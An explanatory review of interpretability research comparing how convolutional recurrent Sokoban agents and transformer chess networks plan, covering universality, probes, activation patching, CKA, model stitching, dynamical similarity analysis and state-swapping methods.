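# Do Different Neural Network Architectures Learn the Same Planning Algorithm?

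## Universality, planning and the agents compared

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training process tunes until the network does well at some task. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses, so researchers have to recover it by studying its activations, the numbers that flow through the network as it runs. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. In several networks that play puzzles and board games, researchers have found something close to planning. The activations encode moves some way in the future, and altering those activations changes what the network does now. These networks have quite different designs, or architectures. Some pass information mainly between neighbouring squares of the board, while others pass it between any two squares at once. Whether they learn the same planning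 algorithm is an open question.

If planning circuits recur across architectures, one careful analysis informs many systems. Otherwise, each architecture needs its own study. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, compared the second case to a world in which every animal species had a completely unrelated anatomy, and doubted that anyone there would study more than humans and a few domestic animals. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that if findings do not transfer, the field should spend less time on small, convenient networks and more on automated methods that work directly on the models people use. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) raises the worse possibility that, if small networks can learn unrelated circuits from identical data, a large model may contain many disjoint circuits for a single task. The paper's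 own results are evidence against this possibility.

### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network's activations track, such as a curved edge in a photograph. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation.

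In an early test, *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) trained four copies of one image-recognition network that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. The team then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated with it best. Some pairs matched almost perfectly, while the worst had correlations of only about 0.3, so the networks shared a core of features and each also had some of its own. Because the architecture was fixed, the experiment measures how much variety chance alone produces, which any comparison between architectures needs as a baseline.

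Olah and colleagues made the broader claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, but labelled it speculative. They had found detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture in four well-known vision networks of different design. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and warned that two units can correlate even if they detect different things, such as fur and dogs. All four networks were convolutional, and the evidence covered only simple features, not multi-step procedures such as planning.

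Chughtai and colleagues distinguished two forms of the universality hypothesis while studying how small networks learn a family of algebraic operations. Weak universality means that networks share the high-level algorithm but may implement it with different lower-level components, while strong universality means that they share those components too.

Two sorting programs can illustrate the difference between weak and strong universality. Suppose both sort a list by insertion, taking the items one at a time and sliding each into its place among those already in order. One uses a loop and shifts items along an array, while the other calls itself repeatedly and builds a new list each time. Almost none of their code matches, yet anyone who understands the first program can predict a lot about the second, including that doubling the length of a shuffled list roughly quadruples the work. These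 programs satisfy weak universality but not strong universality. If one of them is replaced with a merge sort, which cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, even weak universality fails. Doubling the length now only a little more than doubles the work, and understanding insertion doesn't help anyone find a bug in the merging step. Comparing outputs alone would not reveal this difference, because both programs still produce the same output for every list.

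*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) judges that recurring features and circuits support the weak form of universality. It finds less support for the strong form, because the evidence comes mostly from numerical measures of similarity between activations, and recent studies have found those measures fragile. In a direct test across language model architectures, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with Mamba, which carries a running state along the text. It found mostly similar features, and closely analogous circuits for one well-studied task. Mamba stores information about each word one position late, which seems to be a difference in implementation rather than in the underlying algorithm.

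The two-way split may still be too coarse. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a comparison of two models of computer code, reports that the same concepts had dedicated circuits in both models, but that the models processed them at different depths and the circuits built up differently over layers. With only two models, the study cannot determine whether architecture, training data or chance caused the differences. But it shows that networks can have circuits for the same concepts and organise them differently, so a verdict of "universal" or "not universal" can hide a mixed result.

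### Sokoban and chess

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle on a grid of floor and wall squares. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond has no wall or box. The player cannot pull boxes. In the version common in planning research, the playable area is eight squares by eight, with four boxes and four targets. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a typical reward scheme: the agent loses 0.01 per step, gains 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

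Because boxes can only move away from the player, some pushes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, since the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against a straight wall can only slide along it. Pushing a box onto the nearest target earns an immediate reward, but if the box now blocks the only corridor to another target, the level is lost, perhaps dozens of moves before that becomes obvious. An agent that always picks the move that looks best at the moment will make such mistakes. Sokoban with levels of unlimited size is also PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

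The chess research studies policy networks. A policy network takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move in one forward pass, meaning a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers. It does no outside search, so it never tries a move on the board and runs again on the result. Most of this research uses networks from Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a leading chess engine. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines one with 15 layers and 109 million weights. For each move *m*, this network computes a score *z*(*m*) from the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities: *p*(*m*) = exp *z*(*m*) / Σ exp *z*(*k*), where the sum runs over all legal moves *k*. Choosing moves this way, the network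 has a rating above 2600 on the public chess site Lichess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Leela series as playing at grandmaster level without search.

The chess networks were trained on the results of a search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the full engine explores many continuations from each position, guided by the policy and by a separate output that predicts the result of the game. Training then pushes the policy towards the proportions in which the search visited each move, so the policy network learns to guess in one pass what a search would have concluded. The Sokoban agents had no search to learn from. They are model-free, which means they learn from rewards by reinforcement, without being given or explicitly taught a model of their environment.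 If a Sokoban agent and a chess network plan differently, the cause could therefore be the game or the training rather than the architecture.

### Planning, look-ahead and search

Planning means choosing an action by forming possible future action sequences and evaluating their predicted consequences. This definition follows Bush and colleagues, who set three conditions: the agent forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting where they lead, and the plans influence what it does. Older definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit world model, a component that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. Bush and colleagues dropped this requirement because a model-free agent would fail it by definition, whatever its activations contained.

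Look-ahead is a weaker property. A network has it if it represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one, whether or not it compares several plans. In one puzzle from Jenner and colleagues' study, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Without the rook move, the knight move loses a piece for nothing. A network that picks the knight move because its activations already represent the rook on h4 has look-ahead, even if it represents no alternative line.

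Search also requires generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating them and selecting among them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan that controls their agent's behaviour but no sign that the agent holds several plans at once and compares their values. They concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. Bush and colleagues studied an agent of the same design and described its algorithm as resembling a search that extends paths from boxes and from targets in parallel. The two groups differ partly on the evidence and partly on what counts as search. Leela's chess network is a similar borderline case. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that it can process board states up to seven moves ahead and takes more than one line of play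 into account. This is closer to search, but it is still unclear how the network chooses between the lines.

In every case, the rival explanation is that the network has learned many heuristics, rules that lead from the present position to a move without representing the future. For example, a network can follow the rule "attack two pieces at once with a knight" by spotting the opportunity from the geometry of the board. Enough such rules might produce very strong play, and even behaviour that looks like planning, which is why Bush and colleagues did not accept good results on hard levels as proof. Look-ahead differs from a heuristic because it represents the future before selecting a move, and that representation is visible only inside the network. Finding it does not rule out heuristics, because a network can use both. Sandmann and colleagues identified chess positions in which look-ahead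 works normally and the winning move ranks first in the middle layers, but a learned preference for safer play overrides it near the output.

### How information crosses the board

The game-playing networks keep an activation vector (a list of numbers) for each square of the board and update it layer by layer. Their architectures differ in which other squares can contribute to a square's update.

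A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filter at every position of the grid. With a filter three squares wide, the new vector at a square depends on that square and its eight neighbours, so information travels at most one square per layer. After *L* layers, the vector at a square can depend on a window 2*L* + 1 squares across. Information takes at least seven layers to get from one corner of an 8×8 board to the opposite corner.

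A residual network (ResNet) adds each layer's output to that layer's input instead of passing on the output alone: *x*(*l*+1) = *x*(*l*) + *f*(*x*(*l*)). Information crosses the board no faster in a convolutional ResNet than in a plain convolutional network, but the results of early layers remain available to late ones. Jenner and colleagues note that residual networks tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits, which makes the heuristics explanation more plausible for these networks. Transformers are also residual networks, so this concern applies equally to Leela, which is a transformer.

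A convolutional recurrent network runs the same convolutional layers repeatedly and keeps a memory at every square between runs. The main example is the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC(*D*,*N*), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has *D* layers, which run *N* times per game step, so a DRC(3,3) gets nine layers' worth of computation before each move. Its memory also carries over to the next move, so the agent can keep and improve an unfinished plan. This lets researchers give the agent extra computation, called thinking steps, by making it stay still before it acts. Five thinking steps give a DRC(3,3) another 15 runs through its layers. On each run, every layer also receives a summary of its own previous output, made of averages and maximum values over all squares, which provides a shortcut for information across the board. In Bush and colleagues' agent, that summary is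 64 numbers per layer, enough to send a coarse fact quickly but probably not a detailed route.

Attention lets any two positions in a transformer's input exchange information within one layer, however far apart they are. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a word. For every pair of squares *i* and *j*, a component called an attention head computes a weight *A*(*i*,*j*). Square *i* then receives the sum over all *j* of *A*(*i*,*j*)·*v*(*j*), where *v*(*j*) is a value computed from the activations at square *j*. One head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, and the network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 360 heads. Each layer has its own learned parameters and runs once. The network has no memory of earlier board positions, so any look-ahead has to fit into its 15 layers.

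These constraints make some algorithms easier to implement than others. A local filter that runs repeatedly with the same weights is well suited to extending a path one square at a time. Attention can instead link the landing square of a future move directly to that of the present move. Strong universality between the two designs would therefore be surprising, and it is more promising to look for a shared algorithm at a higher level.

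### Tools for looking inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen concept from a network's activations. For each possible answer *k*, it learns a vector *w*(*k*), multiplies it with the activation vector *g* to get a score, and picks the answer with the highest score. The smallest probes in Bush and colleagues' study read the 32 activations at a single square and predict, for instance, in which direction the agent will next push a box off that square, if it ever does. If such a probe succeeds where the same probe on the raw board fails, the network has computed the information, though it may not use it.

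Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in a given part of its activations. Researchers run the network on one board and replace that part with the corresponding activations from a slightly altered board. If the output changes sharply, it depended on information in that part. Jenner and colleagues measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), where a drop of 2 takes a move from 50% to about 12%. Because the choice of altered board determines what the test can reveal, they selected alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but barely affected a weaker network, to screen out simple heuristics.

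Ablation removes a component, usually by setting it to zero, to see what depends on it. The component can be very small; Jenner and colleagues zeroed single attention weights. But the component may never be zero in ordinary use, so the resulting damage can overstate its importance.

Steering changes a network's behaviour by altering its activations or weights along a known direction. In the simplest form, Bush and colleagues add a probe's vector for *k* to the activations at a square, *g*′ = *g* + *w*(*k*), and check whether the agent then acts as if *k* were true there. Taufeeque and colleagues instead make the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen value, and report that they needed this more precise edit to see effects on difficult levels. Lin and colleagues add a multiple α of a feature's current contribution. Setting α = −1 removes the feature, which is the same as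 ablating it.

Probes, patching and steering need only a vector for each square, so researchers can use them to test the same hypothesis in a convolutional agent and a transformer. But ablating a single attention weight has no direct counterpart in a CNN, where information travels between distant squares through many filters. Evidence about low-level parts therefore differs in form between the two architectures, which makes strong universality harder to test than weak universality.

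## How to tell whether two networks run the same algorithm

Matching neurons one by one is the most direct way to compare two networks, and it fails even when the networks share a design, as the poorly matched neurons in Li and colleagues' four networks showed. A neuron here is one entry in an activation vector. To compare a transformer with a convolutional agent this way, a researcher would have to pair each neuron in one with a neuron that does the same job in the other, then compare their connections.

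Two networks can compute the same function with different activations, partly for an algebraic reason. Suppose a layer has activations *X* and passes the product *XW* to the next layer, where *W* is a matrix of weights. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that multiplying *X* by an invertible matrix *A*, and *W* by its inverse, leaves this product unchanged, because *XA*·*A*⁻¹*W* = *XW*. Each neuron in the layer is now a blend of several old ones, but the network's output is the same. An independent researcher's post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, reports this kind of mixing between two transformers trained with the same architecture and task but different random seeds. Their internal activations differed by what looked like a random rotation. Networks also store several features in overlapping sets of neurons,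 which can distort standard similarity scores, as *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

Between architectures, even the layers don't line up, since a DRC(3,3) reuses the same three layers and Leela runs 15 different ones.

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with animals. Alex Williams writes in *Mind over metrics* (The Transmitter) that researchers have long been able to compare small invertebrate circuits, but could not record enough neurons per animal to compare the mammalian cortex properly. Better recording technology now lets them compare whole populations of neurons, and they have invented well over 30 measures for doing so. Williams recommends reporting several measures and treating a score as a clue to a mechanism. He gives the example of a 1960s finding that mammals with a thicker inner kidney region produce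 more concentrated urine, which mattered because it helped confirm how the kidney concentrates urine.

### Comparing the shape of the activations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two networks without matching their neurons. Researchers show both networks the same inputs and record the activations. For each network, they compute how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, which gives a table with one row and one column per input. They then calculate a single number that measures how well the two tables agree.

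Suppose two networks with two neurons each process the same four boards. Network A responds with (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5). Network B responds with (3, 4), (−3, −4), (−4, 3) and (4, −3), which are A's responses rotated by about 53 degrees. No neuron in A has a correlation above 0.8 with any neuron in B. But for every pair of boards, the dot product of the responses is the same in both networks. For example, it is −25 for boards 1 and 2, and 0 for boards 1 and 3. RSA therefore gives a perfect match.

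The two tables must be built from the same inputs, which is a serious restriction for research on planning. The Sokoban agents take Sokoban levels and Leela takes chess positions, so neither RSA nor the other geometric measures can compare them directly.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) uses the same recordings to find a weighted sum of neurons in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and usually averages the correlations to get a score. Any invertible linear mixing of a network's neurons, including stretching, leaves the score unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property gives the same score for all networks once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. A layer with 32 activations at each of 64 squares has 2,048 neurons, so CCA would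 need more than 2,048 boards to tell networks apart.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. *X* and *Y* hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, shifted so that each column averages zero. Then

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖*M*‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of *M*. The score runs from 0 to 1. For networks A and B, *Y*ᵀ*X* has the rows (30, −40) and (40, 30), whose squares add up to 5,000. *X*ᵀ*X* and *Y*ᵀ*Y* both have 50 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so each has norm √5,000. CKA is 5,000/5,000 = 1, and the rotation has made no difference.

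Stretching does affect CKA. If a third network responds with (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), its CKA with network A is only 0.73, although CCA is still a perfect 1. Kornblith and colleagues argue that this sensitivity is desirable because the directions in which activations vary most are consistent between training runs and matter for how networks learn. They also tested the measures on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the average CCA correlation 1.4%. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well.

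RSA and CKA are closer than their separate names suggest. Williams notes that they become formally equivalent once RSA includes the centring step.

CKA's emphasis on large variation is a weakness when comparing how networks plan. Suppose each network has one neuron that encodes the layout of the walls with values of ±5, and another that encodes whether the agent will push a box left or right with values of ±1. Over four boards, network C responds with (5, 1), (5, −1), (−5, 1) and (−5, −1), and network D with (5, 1), (5, −1), (−5, −1) and (−5, 1). Their wall neurons match and their plan neurons have zero correlation, yet their CKA is 10,000/10,016, or 0.998. A high score between two game-playing agents could therefore mean little more than that both encode the board.

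### What CKA scores look like across architectures

*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* (2026) compares two-layer transformers with two types of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. It tests networks of matched capacity on five synthetic tasks, covering modular arithmetic, formal languages and retrieving associated items. It measures CKA between all pairs of layers, averaged over eight random seeds, and uses comparisons between networks of the same architecture as a baseline. The two recurrent types resembled each other more than either resembled the transformer. The gap was especially large on Dyck2, a task about correctly nested brackets, where a normalised index of convergence was 0.90 between the recurrent types and 0.55 to 0.68 between them and the transformer.

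The recurrent networks also performed substantially better under the fixed training procedure, so this may reflect performance rather than architecture. A network that has solved a task should differ internally from one that hasn't, whatever their designs. In the benchmark, CKA between architectures was also moderate when all of them performed near chance. Those networks had no working solution, so the similarity must have come from the data or from crude rules of thumb they shared.

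In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) compared networks using a variant of CCA. They found that a trained and an untrained network with the same activation function (the nonlinear step applied to each neuron) could be more alike than two trained networks with different activation functions. A similarity score like this needs at least two baselines, one from untrained networks and one from trained networks of the same architecture with different seeds.

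Vision models also cluster by family. In *The Triangle of Similarity*, Sirikova and Chan (2026) ran 5,000 small photographs through convolutional ResNets, vision transformers and the image-processing parts of several vision-language models. Under both CKA and Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, the transformers formed a tight cluster and the convolutional networks a looser one. Similarity was consistently lower between families than within them. They conclude that architectural family is the main predictor of similarity. But the models also differed in size, training data and training objective, and some of the ResNets had random weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

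They then pruned the models by setting the smallest weights to zero in stages. With 40% of the weights pruned, a model's CKA with its unpruned version often stayed above 0.8, although its accuracy had in many cases dropped steeply. Much of a model's geometry can therefore survive pruning that badly damages its computation. Across 21 pairs of models, similarity before pruning correlated strongly with how robust that similarity was to pruning (*r* = 0.882). Part of this correlation is probably built in, because both quantities start from the same unpruned pair. CKA and Procrustes analysis diverged significantly on 4 of the 21 pairs.

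*Dogs aren't Cars*, a 2026 workshop paper, disputes the emphasis on architecture. Among the vision models it compared, those with the lowest capacity had the most similar representations, as measured by CKA. The paper suggests that small models have room only for the representations any competent classifier needs. Testing on images of dog breeds alone revealed differences between architectures that broader categories had hidden. The equivalent for planning would be to test agents on levels where plausible algorithms behave differently, since they would probably all behave much the same in a corridor with one box.

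### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers cut both networks at a chosen layer and feed the output of the first part of one (the sender) into the second part of the other (the receiver) through a small connecting layer. They train only this connecting layer, then measure how much worse the stitched network performs than the intact receiver. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) stresses that the connecting layer has to be simple, since a powerful one could solve the task by itself. The paper uses a linear map that acts on each image position or token separately. On a game board, such a map cannot move information between squares, so a successful stitch would show that the sender had put the necessary information on squares where the receiver could use it.

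Stitching has an advantage over CKA because it ignores large differences that don't affect the output. It also works between architectures. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) extended it to layers of different shapes in *Model Stitching*. But in small ResNets, they got high accuracy even when the sender's layer came much later than the receiver's. They suspect that the connecting layer finds activations that differ from the receiver's usual ones but happen to give similar results.

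Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched networks trained on unrelated tasks and other types of data into image classifiers. Even random noise worked if it was clustered, presumably because the connecting layer only has to map each cluster to one of the receiver's categories. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026) attributes such misleading results to ordinary stitching, which doesn't account for the input changes each network is insensitive to. A successful stitch is therefore good evidence that the receiver can use the sender's activations, but not that the two networks compute theirs in the same way.

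### Two searches that end with the same plan

Snapshots of activations have a more basic limit. For example, a maze might have 15 rooms. The starting room leads to two rooms, each of these leads to two more, and each of those leads to two more, which makes eight dead ends. The goal is in one of the dead ends, and the only route to it is left, left, left.

One network searches forward. It marks the starting room, then the two rooms next to it, then the four beyond those, and finds the goal once it has marked all 15. A second network searches backward from the goal, marking every room one door further away at each step. It reaches the start after three steps, having marked only six rooms. Both networks then write "left, left, left" into memory in the same format and erase their marks. The algorithms are different, but RSA, CCA and CKA would all give perfect scores on these final activations,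 and stitching the networks together at that point would work flawlessly.

Researchers can tell a forward search from a backward search by looking at the intermediate steps. After one step, the forward search has marked rooms around the start, and the backward search has marked rooms around the goal. Researchers can also erase any mark on the left-hand room next to the start after the first step. The forward search then continues through the right-hand room alone and never finds the goal. The erasure doesn't affect the backward search, which has not reached that room yet.

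Errors are a third source of evidence, and researchers can collect them without looking inside the network. If each network has space for only ten marks, the forward search fails in this maze and the backward search succeeds. If the start and the goal are swapped, the forward search succeeds and the backward search fails. Two networks that fail on the same mazes are more likely to share a method, but some mazes are hard for any method, so the overlap has to be greater than difficulty alone would produce. Researchers also have to compare the networks maze by maze, because averages can hide disagreements. For models of different architecture, Sirikova and Chan measure how similar the predictions are by comparing each model's average prediction over the test set. By that measure, two classifiers that each answer "cat" half the time can count as identical even if they disagree about every picture.

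### The probe problem

A linear probe for the planned route would succeed in both maze networks. In general, probing two agents for a concept the researcher chose in advance can show that both hold the information, but not that they compute it in the same way. If the Sokoban probes also worked on a transformer, for instance, that would not establish a shared algorithm.

Probes for some concepts are almost guaranteed to succeed. An agent that reliably solves Sokoban levels must represent internally which way to push the next box, so a probe for that push should find it in almost any good agent. Probe scores also don't reveal anything the researcher didn't look for. Two agents could both encode the chosen concept while each relies mainly on something else. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) describes a version of this in language models. The models share some features that have no causal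 effect on their answers, while some of the computation that does affect the answers varies with architecture.

Better probes target something that the candidate algorithms treat differently. In the maze, a probe for a room's distance from the start should succeed midway through the forward search, and a probe for its distance from the goal should succeed midway through the backward search. The step at which a probe begins to work also shows the order in which the network builds its plan. The probe's result still needs support from an intervention.

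### Comparing the rule that produces each step

A recurrent network applies the same update rule at every step, so researchers can compare two networks by comparing their update rules. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) precisely defines "the same computation" for such systems. Let *f* be the update rule of one network and *g* that of the other. The two are conjugate if there is a reversible relabelling *h* of states such that *h*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*)) for every state *x*, meaning that updating and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then updating.

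*Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a practical approximation called dynamical similarity analysis (DSA). DSA takes recordings of both networks' activations over time and combines each state with several earlier ones. For each network, it then fits a matrix that linearly predicts how these combined states change. Finally, it computes the smallest distance between the two matrices over all rotations, and a distance near zero indicates similar dynamics. DSA disregards the shape of the path that the activations trace.

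Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 recurrent networks of four architectures, all trained to remember the latest pulse on each of three channels. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had already studied this task as one of three, with 2,880 networks per task, and found that the networks' geometry clustered by architecture but their underlying structure was much the same. The three channels have 2³ = 8 possible memories, which the networks stored as eight stable states at the corners of a distorted cube. Unstable points between the corners direct the activity from one to another. Procrustes analysis again separated the 240 networks by architecture. The DSA distances between networks were close to zero whatever their architecture, and a classifier trained to recognise the architecture from these distances performed near chance.

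In the opposite test, Ostrow and colleagues compared three simulated systems that accumulate evidence for a decision in different ways, and chose inputs that made their average paths indistinguishable. DSA told the systems apart, but the geometric comparison did not.

These results are the clearest demonstration in this literature that different architectures can share a computation while their activations have different shapes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found something close to weak universality without strong universality. When adding up a noisy signal, all the architectures used essentially the same strategy, but the simplest networks stored the running total along one direction of activation space, while networks with gates that control their memory spread it over many directions.

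Godara and colleagues object that DSA searches through the wrong set of transformations. It can make different systems look the same, because some rotations of the matrices do not correspond to any relabelling of states. It can also make equivalent systems look different, because some genuine relabellings do not act as rotations. They conclude that neither a small nor a large DSA distance establishes whether two systems are equivalent. Their own method considers only transformations derived from candidate relabellings, and it recognised equivalent systems that DSA missed. In those tests, however, the researchers supplied a family of candidates that contained the right one, which nobody could do for a large game-playing network.

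Conjugacy may also be too strict for questions about planning. If one network extends its plan by one square per update and another by two, they will generally not be conjugate, though most people would say they use the same algorithm at different speeds. Conjugacy also compares repeated updates, which a transformer like Leela does not have.

### Swapping internal states

More direct evidence comes from moving part of one network's internal state into another and checking whether the second network behaves as expected. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) introduced a way to do this in both directions. The networks, which included GRUs, LSTMs and small transformers, learned number tasks. In one task, the network sees between 1 and 20 objects, then a trigger, and has to produce as many responses as there were objects. Suppose one network has seen five objects and a second has seen nine.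 If the part of the first network's state that holds the count replaces the corresponding part of the second's, the second network should respond five times.

To find the corresponding parts, Grant learns a rotation for each network, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, which gathers the relevant information into the same few dimensions. If *D* selects these dimensions, the first network's new state is

*h*′ = *Q*₁⁻¹[(1 − *D*)*Q*₁*h*₁ + *D*·*Q*₂*h*₂].

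The networks' weights stay fixed. The method measures the share of swaps after which the receiving network behaves as the other network's count predicts, using examples that were not used to learn the rotations. The comparison excludes anything unrelated to the chosen variable. Stitching, by contrast, can use information that the sending network contains but never uses, and it runs in only one direction. Swapping requires only a variable that both networks plausibly hold, so their tasks can differ. Grant used swapping to show that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on their task.

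A transformer can solve the counting task without counting, by reading off its position in the sequence. Grant blocked this shortcut by inserting meaningless items at random, each with a probability of 0.2, when training the transformers. Without this change, the transformers might have given the same answers as the recurrent networks by a different method.

A successful swap proves that two networks hold interchangeable information at the chosen points, but not that they computed it in the same way. For example, the two maze networks could exchange finished plans successfully, and only swaps made halfway through the search would fail. Evidence for a shared algorithm therefore requires successful swaps at several stages, each corresponding to a step of the proposed algorithm.

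### Testing equivalence without knowing the algorithm

All of this requires a candidate algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a method meant to work without one. The method first makes variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task, so each variant should still run the original algorithm. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If both networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer about half the time. If they use different ones, the variant should nearly always be closer. Each of *n* rounds makes this comparison twice, once for each network, and *s* counts how often the variant is closer. The congruity score is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|, which is 1 when the variant is closer in half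 of the comparisons and 0 when it is closer in all of them.

Sun and Toneva tested congruity on transformers whose algorithms they had written themselves, so they knew which networks ran the same one. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list and checked the result, and two counted to detect duplicates. Each algorithm had 100 variants, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. It thus reflected both the exact algorithm and the broader family, which makes it more useful than a yes-or-no test for judging partial similarity.

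Sun and Toneva then tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing a sentence with the right person's name. Earlier work had found different circuits in the two families. Across models from 85 million to almost 3 billion parameters, average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, and they could not determine why.

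They also prove a bound that clarifies what activations can reveal about algorithms. In simplified form,

*d*(*A*₁, *A*₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂) + error terms.

The left side is the distance between two descriptions of how networks work, and *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂) is the distance between the networks' activations. Each κ measures how much the possible implementations of one description can differ. A detailed description allows little variation, so κ is small and similar activations guarantee similar algorithms. A loose description, such as "the network searches for a path", allows very different implementations, so κ is large and similar activations guarantee almost nothing. This makes the result less useful for testing weak universality, which is a claim about high-level descriptions.

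Researchers also have to restrict how they match a network to an algorithm. Sun and Toneva cite a result that, under mild assumptions, any circuit counts as an implementation of any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. Grant guards against this by allowing only rotations and uniform scaling. Congruity is also limited in practice because making the variants requires knowing which components matter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from circuits that others had already mapped. They tested only transformers, so their results do not show how well congruity would work between a transformer and a convolutional agent.

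## How a convolutional recurrent agent plans in Sokoban

In 2019, Guez and colleagues concluded from the DRC's behaviour that it plans. It learned Sokoban from comparatively little data, handled levels with more boxes than in its training levels, and solved more levels when given thinking steps. Its results were comparable to those of MuZero, which explicitly searches over a learned model of its environment. But learned heuristics could also explain these results.

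In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and studied the effect of extra thinking time. Six thinking steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels the agent solved from 76.6% to 81.3%. On the levels it solved only with the extra time, the agent without it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The agent also often delays on its own by walking in a small loop and returning to where it began without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these loops start within the first five steps of a level, and giving the agent six thinking steps beforehand removed about three quarters of the early ones. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The plan that a probe could read from the activations was worse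 than usual when a loop began, and it improved about 60% faster during the loop than at comparable moments elsewhere. These loops therefore seem to be a learned way of getting more computation before an irreversible push.

### An arrow on every square

Bush and colleagues trained a separate DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps rather than 2 billion. They hypothesized that the agent stores its plan square by square, as two concepts. The agent approach direction of a square is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The value of each concept is either one of the four directions or "never".

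Each square's label depends on what the agent does later in the level, so Bush and colleagues ran the agent on 3,000 levels and labelled the squares afterwards. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the 32 activations at each square. Each probe has only 160 parameters, far too few to compute a route by itself. For comparison, they trained baseline probes on the raw contents of the same square.

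The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would have high accuracy. The team therefore used the macro F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms for each of the five answers and averages the results. For box pushes, the probes scored 0.87, 0.93 and 0.87 at the three layers, against 0.25 for the baseline. For the agent's own moves, they scored between 0.80 and 0.86, against 0.23. Giving the probes the eight neighbouring squares as well doubled the box-push score on the raw board to 0.52, but raised the best score on the agent's activations only to 0.95. The information about each square is thus mostly stored at that square.

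The agent's plan resembles a map with arrows drawn on it more than a list of moves such as "left, left, up". The same method ruled out a stored list of moves. Probes for the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than their baseline, even though they read the whole board and had 64 times as many parameters.

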